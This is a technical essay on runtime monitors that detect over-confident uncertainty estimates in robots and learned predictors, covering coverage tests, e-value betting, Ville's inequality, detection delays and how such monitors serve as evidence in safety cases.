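# Runtime Monitors for Over-Confident Predictors as Evidence in Safety Cases

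## Over-confident predictions, runtime monitors and safety cases

Many autonomous systems act on predictions with a stated uncertainty, and become dangerous when that uncertainty is too small. A runtime monitor for over-confidence compares a deployed system's predictions with actual outcomes, and raises an alarm when the outcomes fall outside the stated ranges too often. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Valentin (2026) proposed citing such a monitor in a safety case in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*.

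The paper opens with a robot whose software estimates that a cliff edge is 1.5 m away. A planner cannot tell from that number alone whether it is safe to go on. Valentin proposes reporting a spread as well, in this case a normal distribution centred on 1.5 m with a variance of 0.3 m², or a standard deviation of about 0.55 m. If the planner keeps the robot at least three standard deviations from the edge, the margin is 1.64 m, so the robot is already too close and has to back off. If the software instead reports a standard deviation of 0.3 m while its actual errors stay the same, the margin shrinks to 0.9 m and the planner lets the robot advance another 0.6 m. The chance that the robot is then over the edge is about 1 in 20, although the reported standard deviation implies about 1 in 740.

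Similarly, planners for moving obstacles often impose a chance constraint, a rule that the probability of collision must stay below a set value, and convert it into a keep-out zone around each obstacle. In *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025), cutting the stated covariance of an obstacle's position to a tenth halves the keep-out distance, from 1.72 m to 0.86 m, and makes the robot react later. With a larger stated uncertainty, the robot reacts earlier and takes a longer path.

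Intervals that are too narrow are more dangerous than intervals that are too wide, because they expose the robot to risks that nobody has accounted for, whereas wide ones usually just make it slow. Valentin therefore designs the test to reject only intervals that are too narrow, and recommends widening the intervals whenever a predictor fails.

That advice suits the cliff robot, but it has at least one exception. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) tested a simulated robot in a corridor full of pedestrians, deliberately misstating the uncertainty in the robot's own position and in the pedestrians' future positions. Some results from the densest crowd fit the advice. With both uncertainties understated, the planner's average predicted collision risk was 0.09%, yet the robot was within collision distance of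 a person in 4.82% of time steps, and it reached its goal in 87.72% of runs. Overstating only the pedestrian uncertainty raised that success rate to 95.41% but made journeys longer. But when both were overstated, success fell to 67.33% and the robot drove faster. The paper attributes this to probability dilution, in which the collision probability spreads so thinly over the map that it drops below the planner's threshold everywhere. It is therefore reasonable to assume that too wide a margin only reduces performance when the margin covers one uncertain quantity, but that assumption needs checking wherever a planner combines several.

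### Calibration, coverage and over-confidence

A probabilistic predictor outputs a distribution or an interval for an outcome, not a single value. It is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Suppose it makes 100 forecasts, each with an interval that should contain the outcome with 90% probability, called the nominal level. If 80 of the outcomes fall inside their intervals, the predictor's coverage is 80%. Coverage below the nominal level means the predictor is over-confident, with intervals too narrow for the errors that occur. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) points out that a plan can then avoid every stated 90% region and still end in a collision.

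A single miss doesn't prove that a predictor is over-confident, because a calibrated predictor would miss about ten of these hundred forecasts. The number of correct forecasts also varies by chance. If the forecasts are independent, a calibrated predictor will get 87 or fewer right about one time in five, but 80 or fewer only about one time in 500.

With enough forecasts, an exact test becomes sensitive enough to reject any imperfect predictor, even one whose shortfall in coverage has no practical effect. Engineers therefore set a tolerance in advance, which is the largest shortfall they accept as harmless. Valentin gives one to five percentage points as typical.

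### Inaccuracy, bias and unfamiliar inputs

Over-confidence means understating the likely error, whether that error is large or small, so it is a different fault from inaccuracy. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) retrained several pedestrian predictors with a loss function that rewards calibration, then connected each version to the same planner. For one predictor on the ETH scene, the average position error rose from 1.14 m to 3.25 m, while the average gap between stated and observed coverage fell from 0.157 to 0.060. Collisions fell from 20% of scenarios to 9%, and travel time roughly doubled.

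The sample is small (44 scenarios, so about nine collisions against four), and the longer detours may result from both the worse position estimates and the better calibration. For another predictor on the same scene, position error fell from 2.26 m to 1.58 m and calibration hardly changed, but collisions rose from 9% to 16%. Neither comparison is strong evidence alone, but together they make it hard to justify using accuracy as a proxy for safe uncertainty estimates.

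Bias in the mean is harder to separate from over-confidence. The usual diagnostic is the probability integral transform (PIT), the predicted cumulative probability at the observed outcome. Over many forecasts, a calibrated predictor's PIT values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Over-confidence concentrates them at both ends, and bias shifts them towards one end. Valentin applied two tests to the same 365 daily temperature forecasts. A test for any departure from uniformity rejected the forecaster because its mean was slightly off, but a test that checked only for overly narrow intervals passed it.

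The narrow-interval test can detect large biases but effectively not small ones, although Valentin describes it as effectively unable to detect bias. If the errors are normal and the stated spread is right, a bias of a fifth of a standard deviation lowers coverage at the 90% level to about 89%. A bias of one full standard deviation lowers it to about 74%, which any coverage monitor will eventually detect. A bias that large counts as over-confidence under the definition above, since the intervals no longer fit the errors. Valentin's robot experiment depends on this loss of coverage, because the fault there is a steady drift that the robot's motion model leaves out.

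*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that check the operating conditions, those that flag inputs unlike the training data, and those that look for signs of failure in the model itself. It stresses that a model can cope with an unfamiliar input and fail on a familiar one. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a survey by an overlapping group, likewise recommends judging monitors by the wrong predictions they catch rather than the unfamiliar inputs they detect.

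After the outcome is known, a calibration monitor checks whether the predicted interval contained it, rather than checking for novelty. This tests directly for over-confidence, but it requires knowing the outcome. A simulation provides the robot's true position at every step, whereas a robot in the field needs another source, such as a better sensor or a later position fix.

### Runtime assurance

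A monitor's alarm improves safety only if something acts on it. Runtime assurance is a design that combines a complex component with a monitor and a safer fallback that takes over when needed. The complex component may be impossible to verify fully, but engineers hope to verify the monitor and the fallback, which are simpler.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the monitored component was a human pilot. A student flying an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. For autonomous machines, *Assuring Learning-Enabled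 Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists fallbacks such as emergency braking, restricted speed and a safe hover. The cliff robot could stop or use a wider margin.

A monitor helps only if the system switches to its fallback while the fallback can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues observe that a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall is already unsafe, even though it has not hit anything, because it cannot stop in time. According to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026), the benefit is limited by how much the monitor covers, how quickly the system switches, what the fallback can do, and whether the parts can fail together.

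Calibration is hard to monitor quickly. The F-16 system could recognise an imminent crash from the aircraft's current state, but over-confidence shows only over a run of predictions. A monitor for it therefore has a detection delay, which is the number of predictions between the onset of over-confidence and the alarm. Such a monitor can detect that a predictor has become unreliable, but it cannot be expected to catch the single bad estimate that sends the robot over the edge.

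### Safety cases and safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), its definition of a safety case comes from the British defence standard Def Stan 00-56. That definition limits the argument to a given application in a given environment, so a safety case for the cliff robot on dry rock does not show that the same robot is safe on ice.

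Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems at the British firm Adelard, define the parts of a safety case. A claim is an assertion about the system, such as that the robot's 90% position intervals contain its true position at least 88% of the time. Evidence is the factual material that supports the claim, such as a coverage count from field trials, and an argument is an explanation of why that evidence is enough. An assumption is a claim made without justification, such as that the wheels will grip in service as they did in the trials.

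A defeater is a specific reason why a claim or a piece of evidence may fail. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of the claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A service log with 80% coverage would rebut the claim about the cliff robot. Discovering that every trial took place in good weather would undercut it. The claim might still be true, but the trials would no longer be good grounds for believing it.

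UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) to connect this argument to a system in service. An SPI is a measured quantity tied to a claim, and crossing its threshold counts against that claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses a traffic cone detector as its example. Before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The SPI sets a limit on the share of nearby cones that the detector misses in each video frame.

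*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that a violated SPI means the claim is false, but that the claim can also be false while the SPI stays within its limit. A silent monitor is therefore weaker evidence than an alarm. The paper also distinguishes lagging indicators, such as accident counts, from leading ones, which warn before a loss, and notes that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. An over-confidence alarm would be a leading indicator if it came early enough.

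### Why testing before deployment does not settle calibration

The calibration of classical estimators such as the Kalman filter follows from stated assumptions about motion and noise. Learned predictors have no such derivation, as Valentin notes, so claims about their calibration rest on tests. Ferreira and colleagues consider it impossible to validate a learned perception system over its whole operating domain because the inputs have too many dimensions.

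Even a large, careful test measures an average over the conditions it includes. Suppose a predictor covers 95% of outcomes by day and 85% at night. A test split evenly between day and night would show 90% coverage. If the operator then uses the predictor only at night, coverage drops to 85%, even though the model hasn't changed. A change in calibration after deployment is called calibration drift.

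Accuracy checks may give little warning that a predictor is poorly calibrated. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues compared a standard pedestrian predictor trained and tested on the same scene with one of the same design trained on other scenes. Averaged over four scenes, the calibration error rose from 0.109 to 0.196, while the position error rose only from 0.56 m to 0.62 m, although it more than doubled on one scene. The difference was clearest on the UNIV scene, where the position error grew by about a sixth and the calibration error more than doubled. The calibration measure counts intervals that are too wide as well as those that are too narrow, so the results show a loss of calibration, but not specifically greater over-confidence.

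Formal guarantees also depend on assumptions that can fail in operation. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues modelled an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and used a verification tool to check that it would meet its mission requirements. They assumed bounded errors in the sonar readings and in the vehicle's response to commands, but murky water or a strong current could violate either assumption. Conformal prediction, which sets the width of intervals from past errors, can guarantee average coverage when new data are statistically interchangeable with the old. Spotorno and colleagues point out that a change of operating regime can violate that condition. Ruchkin and colleagues conclude that engineers should keep their design-time guarantees and monitor whether the underlying assumptions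 still hold during operation.

### The proposal and the evidence that bears on it

Valentin offers a concrete version of such a monitor. It watches a simulated robot's position estimates, accumulates evidence of over-confidence after each one, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a fixed threshold. Valentin then runs a sensitivity sweep, repeating the run with three sizes of unmodelled drift to record how the monitor responds to different degrees of mismatch between the predictor's model and the world. In the proposed safety case, a certifier cites the monitor as the means of detecting calibration drift in deployment, and cites the sweep as evidence that the monitor's response scales predictably with the size of the mismatch. A safety case would also need to show that an alarm leads to a safer outcome. Valentin's experiment does not test this, because it ends at the alarm and includes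 no fallback.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims:

- Statistical theory gives a limit on false alarms and the conditions under which it holds.
- Simulation sweeps measure how often and how soon the monitor responds to faults of known size.
- Benchmark streams and recorded data expose monitors to errors that the experimenters did not design.
- Service records from satellite navigation, bank risk forecasting and clinical medicine document how related checks have performed in long use.
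- Measurements of the safety gained compare accidents or near misses with and without a monitor and its fallback.

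## Theory: how a monitor accumulates evidence of over-confidence

### The coverage test for a fixed batch

The simplest check for over-confidence counts hits, meaning outcomes that fall inside their predicted intervals. If a predictor is calibrated, each of its 90% intervals has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, and if its forecasts are also independent, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution. In a batch of 100 forecasts, such a predictor gets 84 hits or fewer about 4% of the time, and 85 or fewer about 7% of the time. An engineer who accepts at most a 5% chance of a false alarm would therefore reject the predictor at 84 hits or fewer.

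This works for a validation set whose size the engineer fixes in advance, but not for a check that runs throughout operation. Suppose a robot makes one position estimate per second, and its software tests each successive batch of 100. Each batch has a 4% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 50% after 17 batches (28 minutes) and 98% after 100 batches (less than three hours). *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) gives the same warning about checking a model daily for a year.

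Retesting the whole record after each new prediction doesn't help either. A calibrated predictor's hit count fluctuates around its expected value, and the gap, measured in standard deviations, eventually exceeds any fixed limit. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about this to the 1940s and quote Anscombe's name for it, "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Even limited peeking raises the error rate. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated common tests for comparing two forecasters and let the data influence when to stop. Tests with a nominal 5% error rate then rejected up to 15% of the time.

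Testing calibration only at the end of a planned period keeps the test's error rate correct but can miss a fault. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who plans to check calibration after a year. If the forecasts are too warm for six months and too cold for the next six, they can look calibrated over the whole year. A runtime monitor therefore needs a measure of evidence that stays valid when someone checks it after every prediction.

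### Betting against the predictor

Ramdas and colleagues explain such a measure through gambling. A gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on each forecast in turn, at odds that are fair if the predictor's stated probabilities are right. Fair odds give no expected profit, so a gambler who becomes rich has evidence that the stated probabilities are wrong.

The factor by which one bet multiplies the gambler's money is an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true. The product of successive e-values is the running evidence. To bet on coverage, the engineer chooses two numbers: the nominal level λ, and p_alt, a lower coverage that an over-confident predictor might have. The rule is then:

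- A hit multiplies the running evidence by p_alt/λ.
- A miss multiplies it by (1 − p_alt)/(1 − λ).

Each factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed hit or miss if coverage were p_alt divided by its probability if coverage were λ. With λ = 0.9 and p_alt = 0.8, a hit multiplies the evidence by 0.889 and a miss doubles it.

At exactly 90% coverage this bet is fair, since 0.9 × 0.889 + 0.1 × 2 = 1. At 80% coverage the expected factor is 1.11, so the evidence grows on average. At 95% it is 0.94. A miss always has a larger factor than a hit, so raising the coverage lowers the expected factor. The bet tests whether coverage is at least 90%, so an over-cautious predictor counts as acceptable.

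Henzi and Ziegel proved that this kind of bet is valid for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events, such as a miss. Ramdas and Wang (2024) show more generally, in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, that for many common families of distributions, a bet that is fair at the edge of a one-sided hypothesis is valid for the whole hypothesis. Valentin therefore presents the coverage bet as a textbook construction and claims as new only its integration with the other parts of a calibration check.

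The choice of p_alt doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee, but it does affect which faults the monitor can find. Because the factors multiply, the natural way to measure the evidence's growth is by its logarithm. If coverage is p_alt, the likelihood ratio makes this logarithm grow faster on average than any other fair bet would. With p_alt = 0.8 and a true coverage of 80%, the evidence typically grows by about 4.5% per prediction. With p_alt = 0.5, a hit would multiply the evidence by 0.556 and a miss would multiply it by 5, so for the same predictor the evidence would typically shrink by 14% per prediction. A bet designed for a severe fault can therefore miss a moderate one. Even with p_alt = 0.8, the evidence tends to grow only when coverage is below about 85.5%.

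An engineer who doesn't know what fault to expect can split the initial stake across several values of p_alt and add up the results. This is also a valid bet, as long as the engineer fixes the split before any data arrive.

### Ten predictions by hand

Suppose the engineer sets λ = 0.9, p_alt = 0.8 and α = 0.05, where α is the largest acceptable probability of a false alarm. The alarm threshold is 1/α, or 20. The running evidence starts at 1, and the first ten predictions give these results:

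| Prediction | Result | Factor | Running evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hit | 0.889 | 0.89 |
| 2 | hit | 0.889 | 0.79 |
| 3 | miss | 2 | 1.58 |
| 4 | hit | 0.889 | 1.40 |
| 5 | miss | 2 | 2.81 |
| 6 | miss | 2 | 5.62 |
| 7 | hit | 0.889 | 4.99 |
| 8 | miss | 2 | 9.99 |
| 9 | miss | 2 | 19.98 |
| 10 | miss | 2 | 39.95 |

The evidence is just short of the threshold after the ninth prediction, and the tenth raises the alarm. This predictor is badly over-confident, since a calibrated one would miss six or more times in ten only about one time in 7,000. A predictor with 80% coverage would miss two times in ten on average, and two misses would have brought the evidence to only 1.56. The monitor needs a much longer record to detect a fault of that size.

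The order of the results affects the alarm but not the final product. Five misses at the start would have taken the evidence to 32 and raised the alarm at the fifth prediction. A long series of hits could later have brought the evidence back below 20, but the alarm would still count because the guarantee applies to the first crossing.

### Ville's inequality and the alarm threshold

The threshold of 1/α comes from a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939. If the running evidence starts at 1 and no bet has an expected factor above 1, the probability that the evidence ever reaches a threshold b is at most 1/b. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) applies this theorem to calibration, where it limits the probability of wrongly declaring a model miscalibrated to at most 1/b, no matter when or why monitoring stops. Statisticians call such a bound anytime-valid.

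To prove the bound, suppose many robots with calibrated predictors each run the same monitor, which stops when its evidence reaches 20 or after N predictions, whichever comes first. Fair bets keep the average evidence at 1. Stopping doesn't change that average, because the decision to stop uses only results that have already arrived. Evidence can't be negative, so if more than 5% of the robots reached 20, they alone would bring the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1. Therefore, at most 5% can reach 20. The argument works for any N, so the bound also holds for unlimited operation.

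The theorem holds even though the evidence usually declines. For a calibrated predictor and the bet in the table, the running evidence typically shrinks by about 3.6% per prediction. The average stays at 1 only because a few lucky runs grow very large, and Ville's inequality limits how common such runs can be. The proof requires every bet to be fair given all the earlier results, which is a stronger condition than 90% coverage on average.

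The actual false-alarm rate is usually below the bound. de la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, turn the inequality into an equation by adding the three quantities that the proof ignores:

- the overshoot, which is the amount by which the evidence exceeds the threshold when it crosses;
- the expected losses from bets that are worse than fair;
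- the evidence that remains in runs that have not crossed by the end.

The coverage bet limits the overshoot. Only a miss can trigger the alarm, and a miss doubles the evidence, so the evidence at the alarm is between 20 and 40. If the predictor is exactly calibrated and monitoring never ends, the other two quantities are zero, and the false-alarm probability is between 2.5% and 5%.

De la Peña and colleagues also show how to use some of this slack. In one example, they test a fair coin against an alternative that lands heads 60% of the time. Over 150 tosses, a threshold of 20 gives false alarms in 2.95% of runs and detects the biased coin in 64%. Lowering the threshold to 13.15 raises the false-alarm rate to just under 5% and detection to 71%. A robot with fixed-length missions could benefit from the same adjustment, but the lower threshold no longer guarantees a false-alarm rate below 5%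 if monitoring continues past the planned end.

Anytime validity makes the monitor somewhat less sensitive, as Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge. The fixed-batch test above rejects a predictor that misses 16 of 100 forecasts, whereas the running evidence is above 20 after 100 predictions only if there are at least 19 misses. However, the monitor can raise an alarm before the hundredth prediction, and it can continue afterwards without using up its error allowance.

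### The PIT and the folded PIT

Unlike a record of hits and misses, the PIT preserves how far each outcome was from the centre of the forecast. Suppose a forecast for tomorrow's temperature is a normal distribution with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 3 °C. If the outcome is 26 °C, the PIT value u is 0.977, because the forecast gave a probability of 97.7% to temperatures at or below 26 °C. An outcome of 14 °C gives 0.023.

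Valentin folds the PIT around its midpoint, using v = |2u − 1|, to treat errors in both directions alike. The folded value v is the level of the narrowest central interval that contains the outcome. Both outcomes have v = 0.954, so they lie outside the 90% interval but inside the 96% interval. An outcome is a hit at level λ exactly when v ≤ λ, so the share of folded values up to λ is the coverage at that level. A single set of folded values therefore gives the coverage at every level.

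For a calibrated predictor, the folded values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Over-confidence shifts them towards 1, and excess caution shifts them towards 0. Valentin's one-sided test for a fixed batch finds the level at which coverage falls furthest below nominal, and rejects the predictor if the shortfall exceeds √(ln(1/α)/(2N)), where N is the number of forecasts. For a year of daily forecasts and α = 0.05, this threshold is 6.4 percentage points.

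The alternative is to run a separate binomial test at each of several levels. Ten independent tests at 5% would have a 40% chance of at least one false rejection. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the tests, but it is too conservative here because coverage counts at neighbouring levels are nearly identical.

Arnold and colleagues had already built a sequential version of the PIT test. Their bet is a probability density on [0, 1], and its payoff is the density at the observed PIT value. If the PIT is uniform, the expected payoff is 1, so the bet is fair. They fit the density to past PIT values, using a family of curves that can tilt to match a bias or take a U shape to match over-confidence. The bet therefore adapts to the fault seen in past data, whereas Valentin's monitor needs a fixed p_alt.

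They also worked out which bets suit a one-sided hypothesis. For testing whether values are systematically higher than uniform, the valid densities are in effect those that never decrease. Valentin's coverage bet is one of these when written in terms of the folded PIT. It multiplies the evidence by 0.889 for values up to 0.9 and by 2 for values above. The bet is crude, because it doubles the evidence whether the miss is a centimetre or ten metres outside the interval.

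This crudeness matters when a planner relies on a different coverage level from the one the monitor checks. The cliff robot's margin of three standard deviations corresponds to a 99.7% interval, and good coverage at 90% is only indirect evidence of good coverage at 99.7%. One remedy is to run bets at several levels and average their running evidence. The average is valid even though the bets share the same data, so no Bonferroni correction is needed.

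### What the one-sided test overlooks

A one-sided test cannot detect intervals that are too wide. It would have raised no alarm in the crowded corridor that Serfling and colleagues simulated, where overstating two uncertainties together made the robot fail more often.

Bias is a less clear case. When forecasts are normal with the right spread, any constant bias makes large errors more common. The folded value depends on the size of the error, so bias shifts the folded values to the right and lowers coverage at every level. This contradicts Valentin's reason for calling the folded test effectively blind to bias, which is that bias pushes folded values to the left, away from the tail that the test examines.

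Small biases escape detection because the loss of coverage grows with the square of the bias. At the 90% level, the loss is roughly 17 percentage points times the square of the bias in standard deviations. A bias of 0.5 standard deviations lowers coverage by about four points, about as much as errors 12% larger than stated. With 365 forecasts, a bias of about half a standard deviation raises the expected shortfall to the folded test's limit of 6.4 points.

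Valentin's weather data can't settle the question. The forecaster that passes the folded test fails the strict binomial tests, and its running coverage bet at the 90% level also crosses 20 around day 100 to 150 before falling back. A constant bias probably didn't cause these misses, because the average forecast matched the average temperature to within 0.1 °C, while the typical stated standard deviation was 3.2 °C. A bias of that size would lower coverage by only about 0.02 percentage points. The cause was probably something else, such as skewed errors or a run of unusual weather.

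An alarm from the coverage bet means the intervals are too narrow for the errors that occur, but it doesn't show whether the spread or the centre is wrong. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, note the same limitation in their own e-values and suggest using the history of the evidence to choose which periods to examine more closely. Widening the intervals, as Valentin recommends, would restore coverage in either case, but if the centre is biased, correcting it would restore coverage without the extra width.

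### Adding a tolerance

Without a tolerance, whether the binomial test rejects a slightly over-confident predictor depends mainly on the sample size. If the predictor's true coverage is 89% at the 90% level, the test rejects it about 8% of the time with 100 forecasts and about 95% of the time with 10,000.

Valentin solves this by adding a tolerance to the hypothesis. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the binomial test compares the hit count with what 88% coverage would produce, and the folded test adds two points to its permitted shortfall. A rejection then means that coverage is probably more than two points short, which an engineer can relate to a requirement.

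The running bet can include a tolerance in the same way, by subtracting it from λ in both factors. With p_alt = 0.8 and a tolerance of 0.02, a hit multiplies the evidence by 0.8/0.88 = 0.909 and a miss by 0.2/0.12 = 1.667. The bet is fair at 88% coverage and worse than fair at any higher coverage. The ten predictions in the table give a final value of 14.6, so the alarm would not sound until there was at least one more miss.

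Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, provide a general basis for this. They monitor models that have a range for each probability instead of a single value, and they call a bet fair if its expected factor is at most 1 for every distribution within the range. In one of their examples, an agent's intended move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. A bet with a factor of 1.1 for success and 0.4 for failure is fair, because even at 0.85 the expected factor is 0.995. A tolerance on coverage is also such a range, from 88% to 100%.

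Valentin's robot monitor uses the strict bet without a tolerance, so its 5% limit on false alarms applies only to predictors with at least 90% coverage. The evidence tends to grow only when coverage is below 85.5%, but a predictor with 88% coverage still eventually triggers an alarm in between 14% and 20% of runs. This range comes from applying the proof of Ville's inequality to a suitable power of the running evidence. An engineer who regards 88% as acceptable would count all of these alarms as false. The adjusted bet brings the limit back to 5%.

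### The half-plane monitor for particle clouds

The robot in Valentin's experiment estimates its position with a particle filter, which represents the estimate as 500 possible positions, called particles, each weighted by how plausible it is. This estimate has no formula for cumulative probability, so the PIT is unavailable. It is also two-dimensional, so it has no single lower and upper limit. Valentin's half-plane monitor avoids both problems by measuring the particles' positions along one line at a time.

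The monitor starts with running evidence of 1 and repeats these steps after each position estimate:

1. Draw a random angle θ between 0 and 180 degrees, without using the robot's true position. This sets a direction across the map.
2. Project every particle onto that direction. A particle at (x, y) becomes the single number x cos θ + y sin θ.
3. Project the robot's true position in the same way.
4. Sort the projected particles and find the points below which 5% and 95% of the total weight lies. These are the ends of a 90% interval.
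5. Record a hit if the projected true position falls between the two ends, and a miss otherwise.
6. Multiply the running evidence by p_alt/λ for a hit or (1 − p_alt)/(1 − λ) for a miss.
7. Raise an alarm if the running evidence exceeds 1/α.

Only the first four steps are specific to particle clouds. For a predictor that outputs a normal distribution, the monitor can compute the interval directly from the mean and standard deviation, and the remaining steps are unchanged.

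The angle must be chosen independently of the true position to keep the bet fair. If the cloud is calibrated, the interval along any direction chosen this way should contain the true position 90% of the time. Someone who saw the true position first could pick the direction in which it lay furthest outside the cloud, and would then record too many misses even for a calibrated filter.

The interval in step 4 is slightly too narrow even for an ideal filter, because it comes from a finite number of particles. If 500 equally weighted particles are drawn from the correct distribution, the interval between the 25th and the 475th contains the true position about 89.8% of the time instead of 90%. When a few particles carry most of the weight, the effective number of particles is smaller and coverage falls further. With the equivalent of 50 particles, it would be around 88%. Under a strict bet, this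 shortfall would count as over-confidence, which is another reason to include a tolerance.

Random directions let the monitor respond to errors that nobody predicted, but they give a weaker signal. Suppose an unmodelled drift has carried the robot one metre east of the cloud's centre, and the cloud is normal with a standard deviation of 0.4 m in every direction. The 90% interval then extends 0.66 m to either side of the centre. The robot is well outside this interval along an east–west line but appears exactly at the centre along a north–south line. About 54% of random directions would record a miss, while a monitor that always used the east–west direction would record one every time. Valentin notes that choosing the worst direction would raise the alarm sooner but would require knowing the drift beforehand.

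The signal weakens further as the number of dimensions grows, because a random direction is less likely to line up with the error. For a drone with the same error and spread in three dimensions, only 34% of directions would produce a miss. Valentin also describes a version for fixed batches, which tests many directions on the same data, and recommends 5 to 20 directions per dimension. The running monitor draws only one direction per prediction, so it needs a longer record to compensate.

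## Theory: what a false-alarm guarantee leaves open

Ville's inequality limits how often the monitor raises an alarm about a sound predictor. It doesn't guarantee an alarm about an over-confident one, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it. Whether and how soon an alarm comes depends on how severe the over-confidence is, when it begins, how successive errors relate to each other, and whether anyone learns the outcomes.

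### Which faults the monitor is sure to find

Take the bet with λ = 0.9 and p_alt = 0.8. Each hit adds ln 0.889 = −0.118 to the logarithm of the running evidence, and each miss adds ln 2 = 0.693. If the true coverage is c, the average change per prediction is

−0.118c + 0.693(1 − c) = 0.693 − 0.811c

This is zero at a coverage of about 85.5%. If outcomes are independent and coverage is below that value, the logarithm climbs on average and will eventually pass any threshold. If coverage is above it, the logarithm falls on average, and an alarm comes only if there is an unlucky run of misses before the evidence has shrunk too far. At 86% coverage, the chance that an alarm ever comes is 68–73%, calculated by the same method that gave 14–20% at 88% coverage. Otherwise, the robot can operate for years without one.

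Below 85.5%, the approximate detection delay is ln 20, or 3.0, divided by the average change per prediction.

| True coverage | Average change in log evidence | Approximate delay with p_alt = 0.8 | Lowest possible average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | −0.029 | not assured | 5,500 |
| 88% | −0.020 | not assured | 1,400 |
| 86% | −0.004 | not assured | 370 |
| 85% | 0.004 | 780 | 240 |
| 84% | 0.012 | 250 | 170 |
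| 80% | 0.044 | 67 | 67 |
| 70% | 0.125 | 24 | 19 |

The true average delays are slightly longer, because the evidence usually overshoots the threshold on the final miss. At 80% coverage the average is between 67 and 83 predictions. The delay varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 60 predictions, so the alarm could easily take two minutes on a robot that makes one estimate per second.

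The last column comes from a theorem in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025). The theorem covers any test that keeps its lifetime false-alarm probability below α and is certain to detect the fault eventually. For independent data, the average delay of such a test is at least ln(1/α) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the true distribution is from the nearest acceptable one. The bet with p_alt = 0.8 reaches this limit at 80% coverage because it is designed for exactly that fault.

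The gap between 85.5% and 90% is therefore partly a design choice. An engineer can close most of it by staking some of the initial evidence on a milder alternative, such as p_alt = 0.88, but no choice of bet will reliably detect a two-point shortfall in a few hundred predictions. A monitor can do better if it uses more than hits and misses. If the errors are normal and the 80% coverage comes from understating their spread, using the full PIT value lowers the limit from 67 predictions to about 40.

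Adding a tolerance of two percentage points moves the gap. The evidence then grows on average only when coverage is below 84.3%, and the delay at 80% coverage rises from 67 to about 116 predictions. The monitor may never raise an alarm about a predictor with 86% coverage, even though that coverage is worse than the engineer has agreed to accept.

### Faults that begin late

These delays assume that the predictor is over-confident from the first prediction. Calibration drift usually begins later, after the monitor has accumulated evidence in the predictor's favour. At exactly 90% coverage, the logarithm of the evidence against the predictor falls by 0.037 per prediction on average. After 1,000 calibrated predictions it is about −36.7, so the running evidence has shrunk from 1 to roughly 10⁻¹⁶. If coverage then drops to 80%, the evidence must make up this loss before it reaches 20, and the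 delay rises from about 67 predictions to about 890.

The monitor takes even longer to detect drift if the predictor was cautious beforehand. If the predictor had covered 95% of outcomes during those 1,000 predictions, the delay would be about 1,800 predictions. Valentin advises widening the intervals of a predictor that fails. The wider intervals are safer at first, but they also slow the monitor's response to later drift.

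The simplest remedy is to restart the evidence at 1 at planned times, such as the start of each mission. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this for a related problem in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. A barrier certificate gives every state a danger score whose expected value must not rise from one step to the next, and their monitor collects evidence that it does rise. Each episode of operation starts a new test, so the 5% limit on false alarms applies to each episode separately. Over 100 independent episodes, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 99%. They also point out that an alarm is evidence against the certificate's condition and doesn't predict that the system is about to enter an unsafe state. Similarly, an over-confidence alarm is evidence against the predictor's stated confidence and doesn't predict an unsafe state.

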